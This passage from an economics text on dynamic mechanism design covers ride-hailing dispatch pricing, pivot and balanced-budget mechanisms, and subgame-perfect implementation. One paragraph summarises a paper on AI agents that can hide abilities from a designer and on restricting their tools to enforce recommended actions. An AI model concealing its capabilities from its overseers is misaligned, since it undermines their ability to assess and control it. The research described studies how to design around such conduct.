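| Stadium to B | 75 | 85 |
| Within B | 20 | 5 |

Driver 3 collects 5, spends 10 on the trip and pays 5 to exit, so she loses 10 from 10:00 on. Waiting at B had already cost her 10, so her total utility is −20, compared with 50 if she had followed her dispatches. She is 70 worse off because she is in a place where drivers have little to do, not because the platform fined her.

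Drivers 1 and 2 each earn 60 instead of 50, because driver 3's absence makes cars scarcer at the stadium. The riders' total gain falls from 65 to 40. Over the whole evening, welfare falls by 75, from 215 to 140, and driver 3 bears nearly all of that loss.

She would lose nothing, however, by refusing to take the first rider to the stadium. Her fare for that trip is 0 on top of the base amount, which only compensates her for the trouble of having a passenger. If she left the rider behind and drove to the stadium alone, all three drivers would be there at 10:00, the recalculated fares would again be 80 and 75, and she would still earn 50. The rider would lose a trip worth 10. SPIC allows such ties, so a platform that wanted drivers to strictly prefer taking the rider would have to pay them slightly more.

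### The same positions at different prices

Under the STP mechanism, prices depend on more than where the drivers are. They also depend on whether the platform has had to replan.

To see this, add to the two-district example a rider who wants a trip within B at time 0 and values it at 1. Under the best plan, driver 1 carries this rider and then the rider whose value for a trip within B is 8. The driver-pessimal fares for these two trips are 1 and 4, so driver 1 still earns 5.

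If she refuses the new rider and waits in B, both drivers are in the same places at time 1 as they would have been otherwise. But the platform recalculates, and the fare for her next trip is 0 instead of 4. She loses 5 in total, including the fare of 1 that she refused.

This looks much like a penalty, but it satisfies temporal consistency because a driver who had just started work in B would also be offered 0. The definition compares the deviating driver only with newcomers, not with a driver who reached the same position by following dispatches. At time 0, the platform in effect promises its drivers that it will keep to certain prices as long as everyone cooperates. Ma and colleagues describe the mechanism as working without time-extended contracts. That is true after a deviation, but before one, driver 1 follows her dispatches partly because she trusts the platform to keep its promise.

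A driver who follows every dispatch can also lose the promised price if another driver deviates. In the original two-district example, suppose driver 2 goes home at time 0 while driver 1 stays in B as asked. The platform replans, finds that a second driver in B would be worth nothing, and lowers the fare there from 5 to 0, so driver 1 earns nothing. This does not violate SPIC, which assumes that the other drivers follow their dispatches too, but it is another example of why the mechanism lacks dominant strategies.

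The platform could protect her by keeping the old price in B, which would still balance supply and demand. But it would then have to treat her differently from a newcomer in the same situation, which would violate temporal consistency.

### Simulations of three situations

In the simulations mentioned earlier, Ma and colleagues compare STP with myopic pricing for an airport as well as the sports event and the morning rush hour. In all three scenarios, driving or waiting costs 3 per period, and leaving early costs 1 for each remaining period. They draw riders' values from exponential distributions.

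They measure welfare, drivers' regret, and the share of time drivers spend with a rider in the car. Regret is the most a driver could have gained by deviating while the others followed their dispatches.

In the sports event, 15 drivers start at the stadium and 10 at another location, B. Before the event ends, 20 riders want to go from the stadium to B, 10 from B to the stadium and 10 from B to a third place. One period later, between 0 and 100 riders want to leave the stadium for B. The mean value of a trip is 10.

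The STP mechanism produces substantially more welfare than myopic pricing, especially when the crowd is large. By a rough calculation from the average numbers of riders, welfare is about 620 under STP and 450 under myopic pricing when 100 riders leave after the event. Under myopic pricing, a driver who leaves the stadium early loses about 1, whereas one who stayed would earn about 21.

Under myopic pricing, drivers spend only about 60% of the time they are willing to work carrying riders. The measured share is higher because drivers without riders go home at once and are no longer counted. Under STP, the share of time with a rider falls as the crowd grows, because more drivers wait for the event to end. Maximizing this share is therefore a poor goal by itself.

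STP fares from the stadium are almost the same before and after the event. A driver who leaves early incurs costs of 3 for the trip and 1 for exiting, while one who waits incurs costs of 3 for waiting and 3 for the trip. The later fare is therefore 2 higher, which makes the two options equally good.

The rush hour lasts 20 periods, with 10 drivers starting in each of three areas. Up to 100 commuters per period want to travel from a residential area to downtown, for trips with a mean value of 20. Another 100 riders with a mean value of 10 make random trips during the morning. The STP mechanism sends many cars back from downtown to the residential area, some of them empty. Under myopic pricing, equal numbers of drivers go from downtown to the residential area and to the third area, although demand in the two differs greatly. STP achieves higher welfare, and its drivers spend a much larger share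 of their time with riders.

The airport simulation also lasts 20 periods. In each, 40 riders want trips within downtown, with a mean value of 10, and another 40 want to travel to or from the airport, with a mean value of 40. Airport trips take two periods. When equal numbers travel each way, myopic pricing does fairly well. Its results worsen quickly as traffic becomes lopsided:

- When few riders are going to the airport, too many drivers stay downtown and miss the travellers who have just landed.
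- When most riders are going to the airport, too many drivers follow them there and wait in line, while riders downtown cannot find cars.

Under STP, the price of a downtown trip hardly changes with the balance of airport traffic. The fare in the less popular direction is close to 0, because the platform needs those cars to return anyway. Under myopic pricing, the fare is never less than the driver's cost, which is 6 for an airport trip.

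The simulated welfare gains depend partly on how drivers behave under myopic pricing. In the simulations, they accept every dispatch, and those without one either pick a destination at random or go home. Real drivers would look for better fares. In the Super Bowl example, one driver who refused to leave the stadium raised welfare from 25 to 100, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such behavior may move a platform back toward efficiency. The simulations therefore probably overstate what an actual platform would gain by switching from myopic pricing. The sports event simulation also has a bias in the other direction, because all its drivers are already at work, so myopic pricing cannot do harm by attracting too many or too few.

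Ma and colleagues also report that, among drivers who start at B in the sports event, earnings vary widely under myopic pricing but not at all under STP. The theorem guarantees both this equality and the absence of regret under STP, so the simulations measure only how badly myopic pricing does on these two counts. They also do not test replanning, because every driver under STP follows her dispatches and the original plan never changes.

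## Truthful reports and obedience under private information

The STP mechanism needs no reports from drivers, because the platform in Ma and colleagues' model already has all the information it needs. Most mechanisms have to rely on agents' reports of private information. For example, the operator of a computing service does not know what a customer's job is worth, and that value may change from one hour to the next. Private information also makes subgame perfection a poor test of agents' plans, because it leaves a game with very few subgames.

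### How an empty threat comes back

In the entry game from the first section, a subgame started at the incumbent's choice after entry, because both firms knew what had happened by then. Now suppose entry costs either 10 or 20, and only the entrant knows which. After entry, the incumbent can't tell which of two points in the game tree it has reached. No subgame starts there, so the only subgame is the whole game.

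The equilibrium in which the incumbent plans to fight and the entrant stays out is therefore subgame perfect again. Neither firm can gain by changing only its own plan, and with only one subgame the definition requires nothing more. But the threat to fight is still not credible, because the incumbent gets 50 from colluding and 0 from fighting, whatever the entrant paid to enter.

In most mechanisms with private types, chance assigns each agent a type that nobody else sees, so no agent knows exactly where she is in the game tree. To rule out empty threats, a definition must either specify what each agent believes whenever she moves or require her plan to be best whatever the others' types are.

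### Three replacements for subgame perfection

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs. At every point where an agent moves, her strategy must be best from then on, given her beliefs and the others' strategies. Her beliefs must follow from those strategies by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, except after events that the strategies rule out. The rule doesn't apply there, and definitions differ in what agents may believe. This doesn't matter in the entry game, because colluding is best for the incumbent under any belief about the entry cost. The threat to fight therefore can't be part of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

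Whether truthful reporting passes this test can depend on an agent's exact beliefs. In Myerson's sale, described in the first section, a seller with a value of 0 had no reason to lie when she thought the buyer's two possible values were equally likely. If she instead puts the chance of the higher value at 60%, she expects about 36.7 from reporting truthfully and 40 from lying.

Periodic ex post incentive compatibility requires truthful reporting to be each agent's best choice in every period, whatever the others' current types are, provided that the others report truthfully from then on. The incentive to be truthful therefore does not depend on beliefs about those types. Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, add "periodic" because agents must still form expectations about the future and may regret a truthful report once they learn more.

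Lawrence Ausubel's ex post perfect equilibrium, defined in a 2004 paper on an ascending auction for several identical objects, removes those expectations too. It requires that, after every history and for every realization of everyone's private information, the remaining strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the game in which all that information is common knowledge.

For truthful reporting, Ausubel's condition and the periodic ex post condition coincide if types never change, but they can differ if types do change. Suppose a customer can reserve a machine for tomorrow at a price of 8, and tomorrow it will be worth either 0 or 20 to her with equal probability. If she reports this truthfully, she gets the reservation and expects to gain 2. If the machine turns out to be worth nothing to her, she will wish she had said she had no use for it. Her truthful report is periodic ex post optimal but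 doesn't satisfy Ausubel's condition.

| Property | When truth has to be best, if the others are truthful |
|---|---|
| Perfect Bayesian | On average, given the agent's beliefs about the others' types |
| Periodic ex post | For all current types of the others, on average over what anyone learns later |
| Ex post perfect | For all current and later types |

Each property in the table implies those above it, because a report that is best in every case is also best on average.

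### Paying each agent what she adds

Bergemann and Välimäki's dynamic pivot mechanism makes truthful reporting periodic ex post optimal and maximizes welfare. In each period, every agent reports her current type, and the mechanism chooses the decision with the highest expected total value, discounting later periods by a factor δ. An agent's type can change at random, with probabilities that depend on her current type and the decision but not on the other agents' types. The model also covers agents who arrive and leave, since an agent who has not arrived is treated as having a type that values every decision at zero.

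Let W(θ) be the highest expected welfare from now on when the agents' types are θ, and let W₋ᵢ(θ) be the highest welfare the others could achieve without agent i. Her marginal contribution is

Mᵢ(θ) = W(θ) − W₋ᵢ(θ).

The mechanism sets payments so that, from any point on, an honest agent's expected utility equals this contribution. To find the payment for a single period, let G(a) be what the others get from decision a today, plus δ times the best they can expect from tomorrow on if agent i then disappears. If the mechanism chooses a, she pays

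pᵢ = W₋ᵢ(θ) − G(a).

This is the loss that today's decision causes the others, now and later, compared with the best they could have done without her.

Suppose she tells a lie that leads to decision a and is truthful from tomorrow on. Today she gets her value from a minus pᵢ. From tomorrow on she expects her marginal contribution, which is everyone's welfare minus what the others could achieve without her. G(a) contains that last amount with the opposite sign, so the two cancel. Her total is

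(everyone's value from a today) + δ(everyone's welfare from tomorrow on, after a) − W₋ᵢ(θ).

Her report affects the first two terms only through a and does not affect the third. If she reports truthfully, the mechanism chooses the decision that maximizes the first two terms, which leaves her with exactly Mᵢ(θ). No single lie helps her, so by the single-deviation principle no series of lies does either. This holds whatever the other agents' current types and whatever was reported earlier.

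Bergemann and Välimäki apply this to a facility that can do one job per period. Suppose there are three customers, and δ is 0.9.

| Customer | Value of job | Period served | Payment in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 12.5 |
| B | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 50 | 3 | 0 |

In a second-price auction for one slot, A would pay 80. Here she pays only 12.5, the total loss she causes by delaying the other two jobs by one period. B's job falls in value from 80 to 72 and C's from 45 to 40.5. If A claimed that her job was worth only 60, she would go second and pay 5. Her utility, seen from period 1, would be 0.9 × 95 = 85.5, compared with 87.5 if she is honest. The difference of 2 equals the amount by which her lie reduces the group's total value.

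In this example the agents know everything at the start, so collecting reports only once would also work, but it would not if they learned along the way. Suppose a license goes to one firm each period, and a firm learns the license's value only by holding it. Bergemann and Välimäki show that the holder should pay (1 − δ)W₋ᵢ per period. Suppose the holder has two rivals. One is sure that the license is worth 4 a period to it, and the other thinks 0 and 8 are equally likely and would find out after holding the license for one period.

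Without the current holder, the best plan would be to try the unsure firm and switch to the other if the unsure firm's value turned out to be 0. This plan is worth 4 + 0.9 × (½ × 80 + ½ × 40) = 58, so the holder pays (1 − 0.9) × 58 = 5.8 per period, although neither rival expects more than 4 from holding the license next period. The price stays the same for as long as the holder keeps the license, even if the holder's estimate changes.

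The payment depends only on current reports, and an efficient plan remains efficient later, so the organizer needs to commit only to the current period's payments. In Bergemann and Välimäki's setting, agents never receive money and are always willing to stay. Other payment schedules would give the same incentives overall. But if agents' preferences can vary widely enough, this mechanism is the only efficient one that is periodic ex post incentive compatible, keeps agents willing to stay, and stops all payments to and from agents who no longer affect any decision.

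The argument for truthful reporting also requires that each agent's value depend only on her own type. Nath, Zoeter and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, consider hospitals that send scans to outside experts. A hospital's value depends on the expert's skill, so an expert who exaggerates her skill also changes the hospital's calculated gain and therefore her own payment. In their mechanism, agents first report their types in each period and, after the decision, report the value they actually received, which is used to calculate the payments. Agents do not see each other's type reports, so they cannot tailor their second reports to them.

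### Balancing the budget

The three customers in the scheduling example pay the operator 17.5 in all. Partners in a joint project may have no outsider they want to pay. Athey and Segal's balanced team mechanism, published in 2013, maximizes welfare with payments that add up to zero.

The pivot mechanism builds on a simpler team mechanism, which pays each agent the total value that all the others receive. Each agent's utility then equals the whole group's welfare, so she wants to maximize it. Yoon (2020), in *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains*, shows that the two mechanisms belong to one family. In both, an agent's utility is W(θ) minus an amount that does not depend on her own type, which is W₋ᵢ(θ) in the pivot mechanism and 0 in the team mechanism. Every member of the family is periodic ex post incentive compatible, but the team mechanism is expensive. In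 the scheduling example it would pay out 425, twice the total welfare of 212.5.

Athey and Segal reduce the cost by paying agents only for new information. *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Csóka, 2021) describes the payments this way. When an agent makes a new report, the designer calculates how much it changes the others' expected total utility, given everyone's reports from the previous round. She receives that amount from the others in equal shares, or pays it to them in equal shares if it is negative.

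An honest agent's news is zero on average because the forecast already includes any predictable change. An agent's payments toward the others' transfers are therefore also zero on average, and she can't influence that average. The transfers she receives add up over time to the others' welfare, apart from a constant, so she wants the group to do as well as possible.

This reasoning holds only if she knows nothing about another agent's next report beyond what his last one implied. Truthful reporting is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium here, but it is not periodic ex post optimal. Csóka's example shows how much depends on those beliefs. Blue and Red each start with a one-half chance of having a high type, and over two rounds they learn how likely each is to have one. A project then gives each of them 4 if their own type is high and 1 if it is low, and costs Green 6, so it is worth doing only if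 both types are high.

In each round, Blue receives twice Red's last reported probability, multiplied by the drop in Blue's own reported probability, and pays at the same rate if its report rises. Red's payments depend on Blue's reports in the same way. If both report 0 in round 1, each receives ½. Raising their reports is then free, so both can report 1 in round 2, and the project always goes ahead. If there are many agents to share the bills, Blue and Red each expect almost 3, compared with 1 from honest reports. The group's expected welfare falls from 0.5 to −1.

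Blue and Red don't have to agree on this beforehand. When Red reports 0, Blue loses nothing by reporting 1. If Red was honest, the project will not go ahead whatever Blue reports, and if Red was lying, Blue gains. Truthful reporting is therefore weakly dominated for Blue, and remains an equilibrium only because Blue believes Red's report.

Csóka repairs the mechanism by taking reports one at a time, measuring each report's effect given those already made in the same round, and charging that effect to the agents who experience it. Truthful reporting then guarantees each agent a particular expected payoff whatever the others do, and these guaranteed payoffs add up to the highest possible welfare. Like the original mechanism, this version assumes that every agent's initial type is public.

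| | Dynamic pivot | Balanced team mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is best | For all current types of the others | Given beliefs based on the others' last reports |
| Money | Surplus goes to the organizer | Payments add up to zero |
| Agents are willing to stay | After every history | Under further conditions, such as enough patience |

The pivot mechanism is the safer choice if someone outside the group can keep the surplus. The balanced mechanism suits partners whose private information is separate, which is a strong assumption for people who work together.

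### Why these payments do not secure dispatches

Ma and colleagues reject the pivot formula for paying ride-hailing drivers because it can charge a driver in some periods, and a driver who is free to refuse would then do so.

In the earlier example with three locations, the best plan produced a welfare of 7. Driver 1 went from B to C for trips worth 1 and 5, and driver 2 went to A for a trip worth 1. Without driver 1, driver 2 would have produced 6, so driver 1's marginal contribution at time 0 is 7 − 6 = 1.

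| Time | Driver 1's marginal contribution from then on | Her net payment in that period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |

At time 0 driver 1 has to pay 5, although she is only driving an empty car to C. Her presence sends driver 2 toward A. If she then disappeared, driver 2 could produce only 1 instead of 6, and driver 1 pays the difference. She later receives 6, which leaves her with 1 in total.

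If she refuses the first dispatch and waits at B, she pays nothing. By time 1, driver 2 can no longer replace her, so the formula pays her 5 from then on, and she earns 5 instead of 1.

Bergemann and Välimäki's guarantee that agents are willing to stay doesn't prevent this. It only ensures that staying is at least as good as leaving for good, which would earn the driver 0, but she can refuse one dispatch and remain on the platform. Their model also has the organizer carry out the decision, whereas a dispatch has no effect unless the driver follows it.

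Deducting the 5 from later fares would not help either, because that amounts to the driver-optimal prices of the previous section, under which she also earned 5 by waiting. A bond could hold her to the plan, but temporal consistency rules out bonds.

Prices that make drivers obedient can give riders a reason to misreport their values. In the earlier single-driver case, two riders valued trips within A at 5 and 6, and their fares had to total at least 8 to keep the driver there. Ma and colleagues calculate that the pivot formula would charge them only 2 and 3. If the fares are 5 and 3, the first rider can report a value of 2 and still get the trip, paying only 2. They conclude that no mechanism based on welfare-maximizing competitive equilibrium plans makes truthful reporting optimal for every rider.

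### Truth after a lie

The term "truthfulness" is used for two properties. The weaker one is that an agent who has always been honest does best by staying honest. The stronger one is that honesty is also best for her after she has lied. The weaker property is enough to get truthful reports from an agent who never makes a mistake, but the stronger one is closer to SPIC, which also covers histories that begin with a deviation.

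Fines can produce the weaker property without the stronger. Suppose a buyer's value never changes, and the seller asks for it twice and fines her 100 if the answers differ. An honest buyer never pays the fine. But a buyer who misstated her value the first time will probably repeat the wrong answer to avoid the fine.

The weaker property also falls short if a report leaves out something that still matters. Suppose a buyer learns one part of her value for an item in period 1, which is 5 or 10, and the other part in period 2, which is 0, 5 or 10. She reports each part when she learns it, and gets the item for 12 if the two reports add up to at least 12. If she reported the first part honestly, she does best by reporting the second honestly too. But suppose she reported 5 when the first part was 10, and the second part is 5. The item is worth 15 to her, but an honest second report brings the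 total to only 10, so she gets nothing. If she reports 10 instead, she gets the item and gains 3. The seller can fix this by asking in period 2 for the total value instead of the new part.

Yoon's two-period model shows why the fix works. An agent's payoff in period 2 depends on her current type, her current report and her earlier report, but not on what her earlier type really was. A liar is therefore in the same position as an honest agent who made the same earlier report and now has the same type. If truth is best for the honest agent, it is also best for the liar. In general, the weaker property implies the stronger under three conditions:

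- An agent's current type contains everything about her past that still matters for her payoffs and later types.
- An honest agent with the same record of reports could have that type.
- The others' types are independent of hers, so she and the honest agent expect the same from them.

The buyer who reported her value in parts violates the first condition, and the one whose value never changes violates the second.

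The difference also affects how to prove that truthful reporting is an equilibrium. The single-deviation principle compares truthful reporting with one lie followed by truth. If truth isn't best after a lie, a designer has to check whole plans, because someone who lies today will also choose tomorrow's report to suit the lie.

### Lying and then disobeying

Many mechanisms both collect information from agents and recommend actions to them. Obedience means that the recommended action is best for an agent who reported honestly, given what she knows, including what she can infer about the others from the recommendation. Following a dispatch is an example of obedience in a mechanism that needs no reports.

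It isn't enough to check honesty and obedience separately. Suppose a platform doesn't know whether a driver lives in the north or the south of the city, and can't see where she goes after receiving a message. A driver who says she lives in the north gets 8 and a recommendation to go north, where cars are scarce. One who says she lives in the south gets 5 and a recommendation to go south. Driving toward home costs nothing, and driving away from home costs 4. A driver who lives in the south then has these payoffs:

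| | Goes where told | Goes the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Reports south (honest) | 5 | 1 |
| Reports north (lie) | 4 | 8 |

The driver loses if she changes only her report or only her action, but she gains 3 if she changes both, which is called a double deviation. To deter it, the platform has to either pay the same for both reports or observe where drivers go and pay only those who went where it told them.

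Che and Choi model a seller with a queue of buyers. The seller asks each new buyer for her value and then recommends that she join, stay or leave. A buyer could deviate twice, by overstating her value to get into the queue and later leaving against the seller's advice. Che and Choi first find the policy with the highest revenue while ignoring such double deviations, then check that no buyer would want to make one under that policy. This is valid because ignoring a constraint cannot lower the best achievable revenue.

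### The revelation principle over time

In 1986 Myerson argued that no exchange of messages, however elaborate, can achieve more than honest reports and recommendations, even in games with many periods. Given any equilibrium of a communication scheme, a mediator can ask each agent in each period what she has newly learned, work out the messages she would have sent, and privately recommend the action she would have taken. An agent who lies to the mediator and then disobeys, which is called a double deviation, does no better than she could have done in the original scheme by imitating another type's messages and then acting as she liked. Since that wouldn't have benefited her in the original scheme, the double deviation doesn't benefit her with the mediator. However, the argument requires honesty and obedience only from agents who have been honest and obedient so far.

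The argument is sound for Nash equilibrium. Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky showed in 2021 that the principle can fail for sequential equilibrium, which is stricter than perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Sequential equilibrium requires that beliefs after a surprise be close to those agents would form if everyone occasionally made mistakes. When the principle fails, some outcomes are possible only with richer messages. They also proved that the principle holds for a more permissive version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and for sequential equilibrium if there is only one agent or if the agents have only private information or only hidden actions. It may fail when several agents both report and act, such as drivers who know their own costs and choose where to go.

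Tian (2026), in *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions*, extends the principle to agents whose hidden actions also produce information, such as bidders who decide how carefully to inspect an object. An agent's later information then depends on choices that nobody else saw, and her current type may no longer summarize her past. Under some technical conditions, Tian's version has agents report their complete private histories. An outcome that no mechanism based on current types can achieve may still be possible when agents report complete histories.

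To test for joint deviations, the designer first finds the best action for the agent's true type after each possible report, then compares the reports. The driver who lives in the south can therefore get 8 by lying and then choosing her best action, rather than the 4 she would get by lying and then obeying. Tian also finds that the combined loss from private information and hidden actions can be larger or smaller than the sum of the two separate losses.

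A companion paper, Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, applies the two-step test to AI agents that can learn more between reporting and acting. There are fewer lies to deter because the designer can check some claims. A system can hide an ability but can't demonstrate one it lacks. If the designer can also assign the action directly, for example by controlling which tools the system may use, the test no longer needs the step of finding the best disobedient action.

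### What agents learn from the mechanism

A recommendation or an allocation also reveals some of what the designer knows. In Che and Choi's model, the seller therefore tells buyers what to do and nothing more about the queue. A buyer who doesn't know how many others are waiting has to be willing to stay only on average, rather than at every queue length.

Secrecy is harder to maintain when people use the same mechanism repeatedly. In *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, Doval and Smolin (2026) give the example of a seller who knows whether demand is low or high, which are equally likely. The buyer values the item at 1 with probability 1/3 when demand is low and 2/3 when it is high, and at ½ otherwise. The seller gives the item away when demand is low and charges 1.5 when it is high.

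A buyer with a value of 1 thinks the probability of high demand is 2/3, so she expects to pay 1. A buyer with a value of ½ expects to pay ½. Both are willing to take part and have no reason to lie, and the seller earns 0.75 on average, the entire expected surplus.

If demand stays the same and they trade again, the scheme fails because the buyer knows the level of demand after one purchase. If she paid 1.5, she never buys again. Doval and Smolin prove that, when agents learn in this way and their values depend only on their own types, the designer can do no better than to reveal the state and use the best mechanism for it. Here the seller would openly charge ½ when demand is low and 1 when it is high, for an average of about 0.58 per period.

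A seller who keeps records can weaken the buyer's incentives to lie, but only to a limited extent. If the buyer's value changes from period to period, the seller can compare how often she reports each value with how often it should occur, and punish her if they don't match. But the buyer can still swap some high reports for low ones and keep the frequencies right. Doval and Smolin find that, when money can change hands, any allocation of the item that the seller can achieve with records is also possible without them. This result covers who gets the item, not how much the buyer pays.

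## How far the equilibrium can be relied on

Subgame-perfect incentive compatibility (SPIC) does not guarantee that drivers will all follow their dispatches, even though doing so is an equilibrium. A driver may expect other drivers to refuse theirs, agree with them to refuse, doubt the platform's information, or not see that following her dispatch is best.

### What a driver has to expect of her colleagues

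The two-district example gives an idea of how confident a driver must be. Under the STP mechanism, driver 1 should stay in B and driver 2 in A. Driver 1's earnings depend on what both of them do:

| Driver 1 | Driver 2 stays in A as asked | Driver 2 goes to B or goes home |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in B as asked | 5 | 0 |
| Goes to A | 4 | 5 |

As before, the fare in B falls to 0 if driver 2 leaves A. If driver 1 is alone in A, she gets 5, the value of the next rider in line there.

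Let q be the probability that driver 2 follows her dispatch. Driver 1 expects 5q from staying in B and 4q + 5(1 − q) from going to A, so she should stay only if q is at least 5/6, or about 83%. In a district with hundreds of drivers, one driver's refusal would move prices much less, and each driver's best choice would depend on roughly how many others follow.

Driver 2 has no reason to leave A in this example, but in other markets refusing can be part of an equilibrium. Suppose two drivers start in A and driving is free. In the next period, two riders in A value trips at 10 each, and two in B value them at 3 each. The best plan keeps both drivers in A. A third driver could go to B and add 3, so each driver earns 3.

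If driver 2 ignores her dispatch and goes to B, the platform replans with one driver in each district, and the fare in A rises to 10.

| | Both follow | Driver 2 goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 earns | 3 | 10 |
| Driver 2 earns | 3 | 3 |
| Riders gain | 14 | 0 |
| Welfare | 20 | 13 |

Driver 2 loses nothing by going to B, and driver 1 does best by staying where she is. If both follow their dispatches afterward, their strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The market therefore has an equilibrium in which every driver follows the dispatches and another in which a rider with value 10 goes without a car.

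The platform's instructions may not be enough to keep drivers in the intended equilibrium, because the second equilibrium is at least as good for both drivers and better for one of them. The usual reply is that drivers will expect each other to follow the instructions, but Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, distrust this kind of argument. In their example, a manager wants a team to work hard. If the incentive scheme also has an equilibrium in which everybody shirks, the team will probably choose that one.

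### Mechanisms with only one equilibrium

Moore and Repullo set a stricter standard, in which every subgame-perfect equilibrium must give the outcome the designer wants. Economists call this subgame-perfect implementation.

Even when truth-telling is an equilibrium, agents may lie, because there can be other equilibria. Suppose several people know a fact that the designer doesn't, such as how much each of them would benefit from a bridge. The designer asks everybody to report it, acts on the report if all agree, and imposes something terrible if they don't. Everybody telling the truth is an equilibrium, but so is everybody telling the same lie.

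Moore and Repullo add stages to the mechanism to remove the unwanted equilibria. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, work through a version with a buyer and a seller. Both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, but no court can verify the value. The mechanism is meant to make the buyer pay exactly what the good is worth.

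1. The buyer says "high" or "low". If he says "high", he pays 14 and the process ends.
2. If he says "low", the seller can accept 10, which ends the process, or challenge him.
3. If she challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and can then buy the good for 6. If he buys, the seller receives both the 6 and his fine. If he declines, she also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

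Suppose the good is worth 14 and the buyer says "low". If the seller challenges, the buyer has already lost his fine when he chooses between buying and the coin toss. Buying brings him 14 − 6 = 8 and the coin toss is worth 7 to him, so he buys. The seller gets 15 by challenging and only 10 by accepting, so she challenges. By lying, the buyer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, compared with 0 if he tells the truth.

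If the good is worth 10, the buyer would gain 4 from buying at 6 and 5 from the coin toss, so he would decline to buy. A challenge would leave the seller with 5 − 9 = −4, so she accepts the 10. Telling the truth is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium in both cases.

The mechanism has another Nash equilibrium when the good is worth 14, in which the buyer says "low" and plans to decline after any challenge, so the seller never challenges. Subgame perfection rules this out because the buyer would not carry out his plan, just as it ruled out the incumbent's threat in the entry game.

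Moore and Repullo use subgame perfection to eliminate bad equilibria, whereas in SPIC, Ma and colleagues use it to ensure that one good equilibrium survives mistakes, without trying to eliminate any others.

With at least three agents and a divisible good such as money, Moore and Repullo's method can implement any rule that picks a single outcome for each situation. But the general versions are complicated, and the version above relies on fines that a platform in Ma and colleagues' model is not allowed to impose. A simpler remedy may remove particular bad equilibria. If the platform paid drivers an extra 0.10 for every dispatch they followed, driver 2 would lose 0.10 by going to B, and the second equilibrium in the example would disappear.

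### Drivers who refuse together

That payment would not stop drivers who meet again. Suppose the same situation arises every evening and the two drivers take turns going to B. Over two evenings, each earns 3 on one evening and 10 on the other, for a total of 13 instead of 6. Each gives up 0.10 on one evening to gain 7 on the other. The arrangement now depends on the drivers expecting to meet again, as those who wait at the same airport every day do.

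The STP plan is in the core, but that does not prevent this. Ma and colleagues define a plan as being in the core if no group of drivers and riders could leave and do better by themselves. In the example, no group can. A driver and a rider in A could create a value of 10 together, but the plan already gives them 3 and 7. Two drivers without riders could create nothing.

However, drivers who coordinate their refusals stay on the platform and collect higher fares from riders who never agreed to the arrangement. A breakaway group would have to offer the rider in A at least 7 to persuade him to join, whereas the drivers' pact leaves him with 0 without needing his consent.

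Real drivers have tried something similar. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together shortly before flights landed, then switching them back on once surge prices had risen. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (2022) studies such behavior in a model with so many drivers that no single one affects the price. Going offline and returning can be a Nash equilibrium in this model, but it lowers the drivers' total pay if the market is dense enough. A suitable minimum price limits these cycles and the damage they do.

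The airport drivers' trick would not work in Ma and colleagues' model. The platform has every driver's location, and when it recalculates prices, it still counts a driver who refuses a trip but stays put as available. A driver who leaves cannot come back before the planning horizon ends. Both assumptions are hard to defend for an actual app, which cannot rely on a driver whose phone is off. The platform could lock drivers out for a while after they log off, but that would penalize them for using their freedom to stop work.

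### Small doubts about what others know

So far, the good's value has been common knowledge, meaning that the buyer and seller both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Aghion and colleagues show that the three-stage mechanism can fail under even slight uncertainty.

Suppose high and low values are equally likely, and the buyer and the seller each see a private signal that is right about 99% of the time. When the signals differ, the buyer's is nearly always correct.

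Suppose the buyer always reports his signal truthfully. A seller who has seen a high signal and hears "low" will conclude that the buyer saw a low signal. In this example, she should be 99.5% sure that the good is worth only 10. Challenging him would probably leave her with −4, so she accepts his report. But a buyer with a high signal can foresee this, so he says "low" and pays 10 instead of 14. Truthful reporting is therefore not an equilibrium. Aghion and colleagues prove that, however small the doubts are, there is no equilibrium close to truthful reporting either, even if both sides may randomize.

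A different kind of doubt about the good's value can bring back the bad equilibrium. Suppose that when the signals differ, the low one is usually right. In the bad equilibrium, the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. If she did, he could take it as a sign that she had seen a low signal, decide that the good was probably worth 10, and decline to buy. He would not have carried out this threat when he knew the value, but now he would.

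They also prove a general result about rules that are not Maskin monotonic. Maskin monotonicity requires that an outcome remain the choice if preferences change without making anyone rank it lower against any alternative. Moore and Repullo point out that charging households for a bridge according to how much they value it violates this condition, because monotonicity forbids raising a household's share when it comes to value the bridge more. The rule in the buyer's example also violates it, because the price has to rise from 10 to 14 with the good's value.

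Any mechanism with finitely many moves that implements such a rule in subgame-perfect equilibrium also has an equilibrium with a wrong outcome under some arbitrarily small doubts. That equilibrium is sequential, so requiring sensible beliefs after unexpected moves does not rule it out.

One reply is that the theorem allows unrealistic doubts. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) argues that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and limits the doubts it considers accordingly. This restriction solves only part of the problem in the buyer's case. If he knows exactly what the good is worth to him, he will buy at 6 whenever it is worth 14. A seller with a high signal will then challenge a buyer who always says "low", and the bad equilibrium disappears. But truthful reporting is still not an equilibrium, because a seller who believes that buyers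 are honest has no reason to challenge one.

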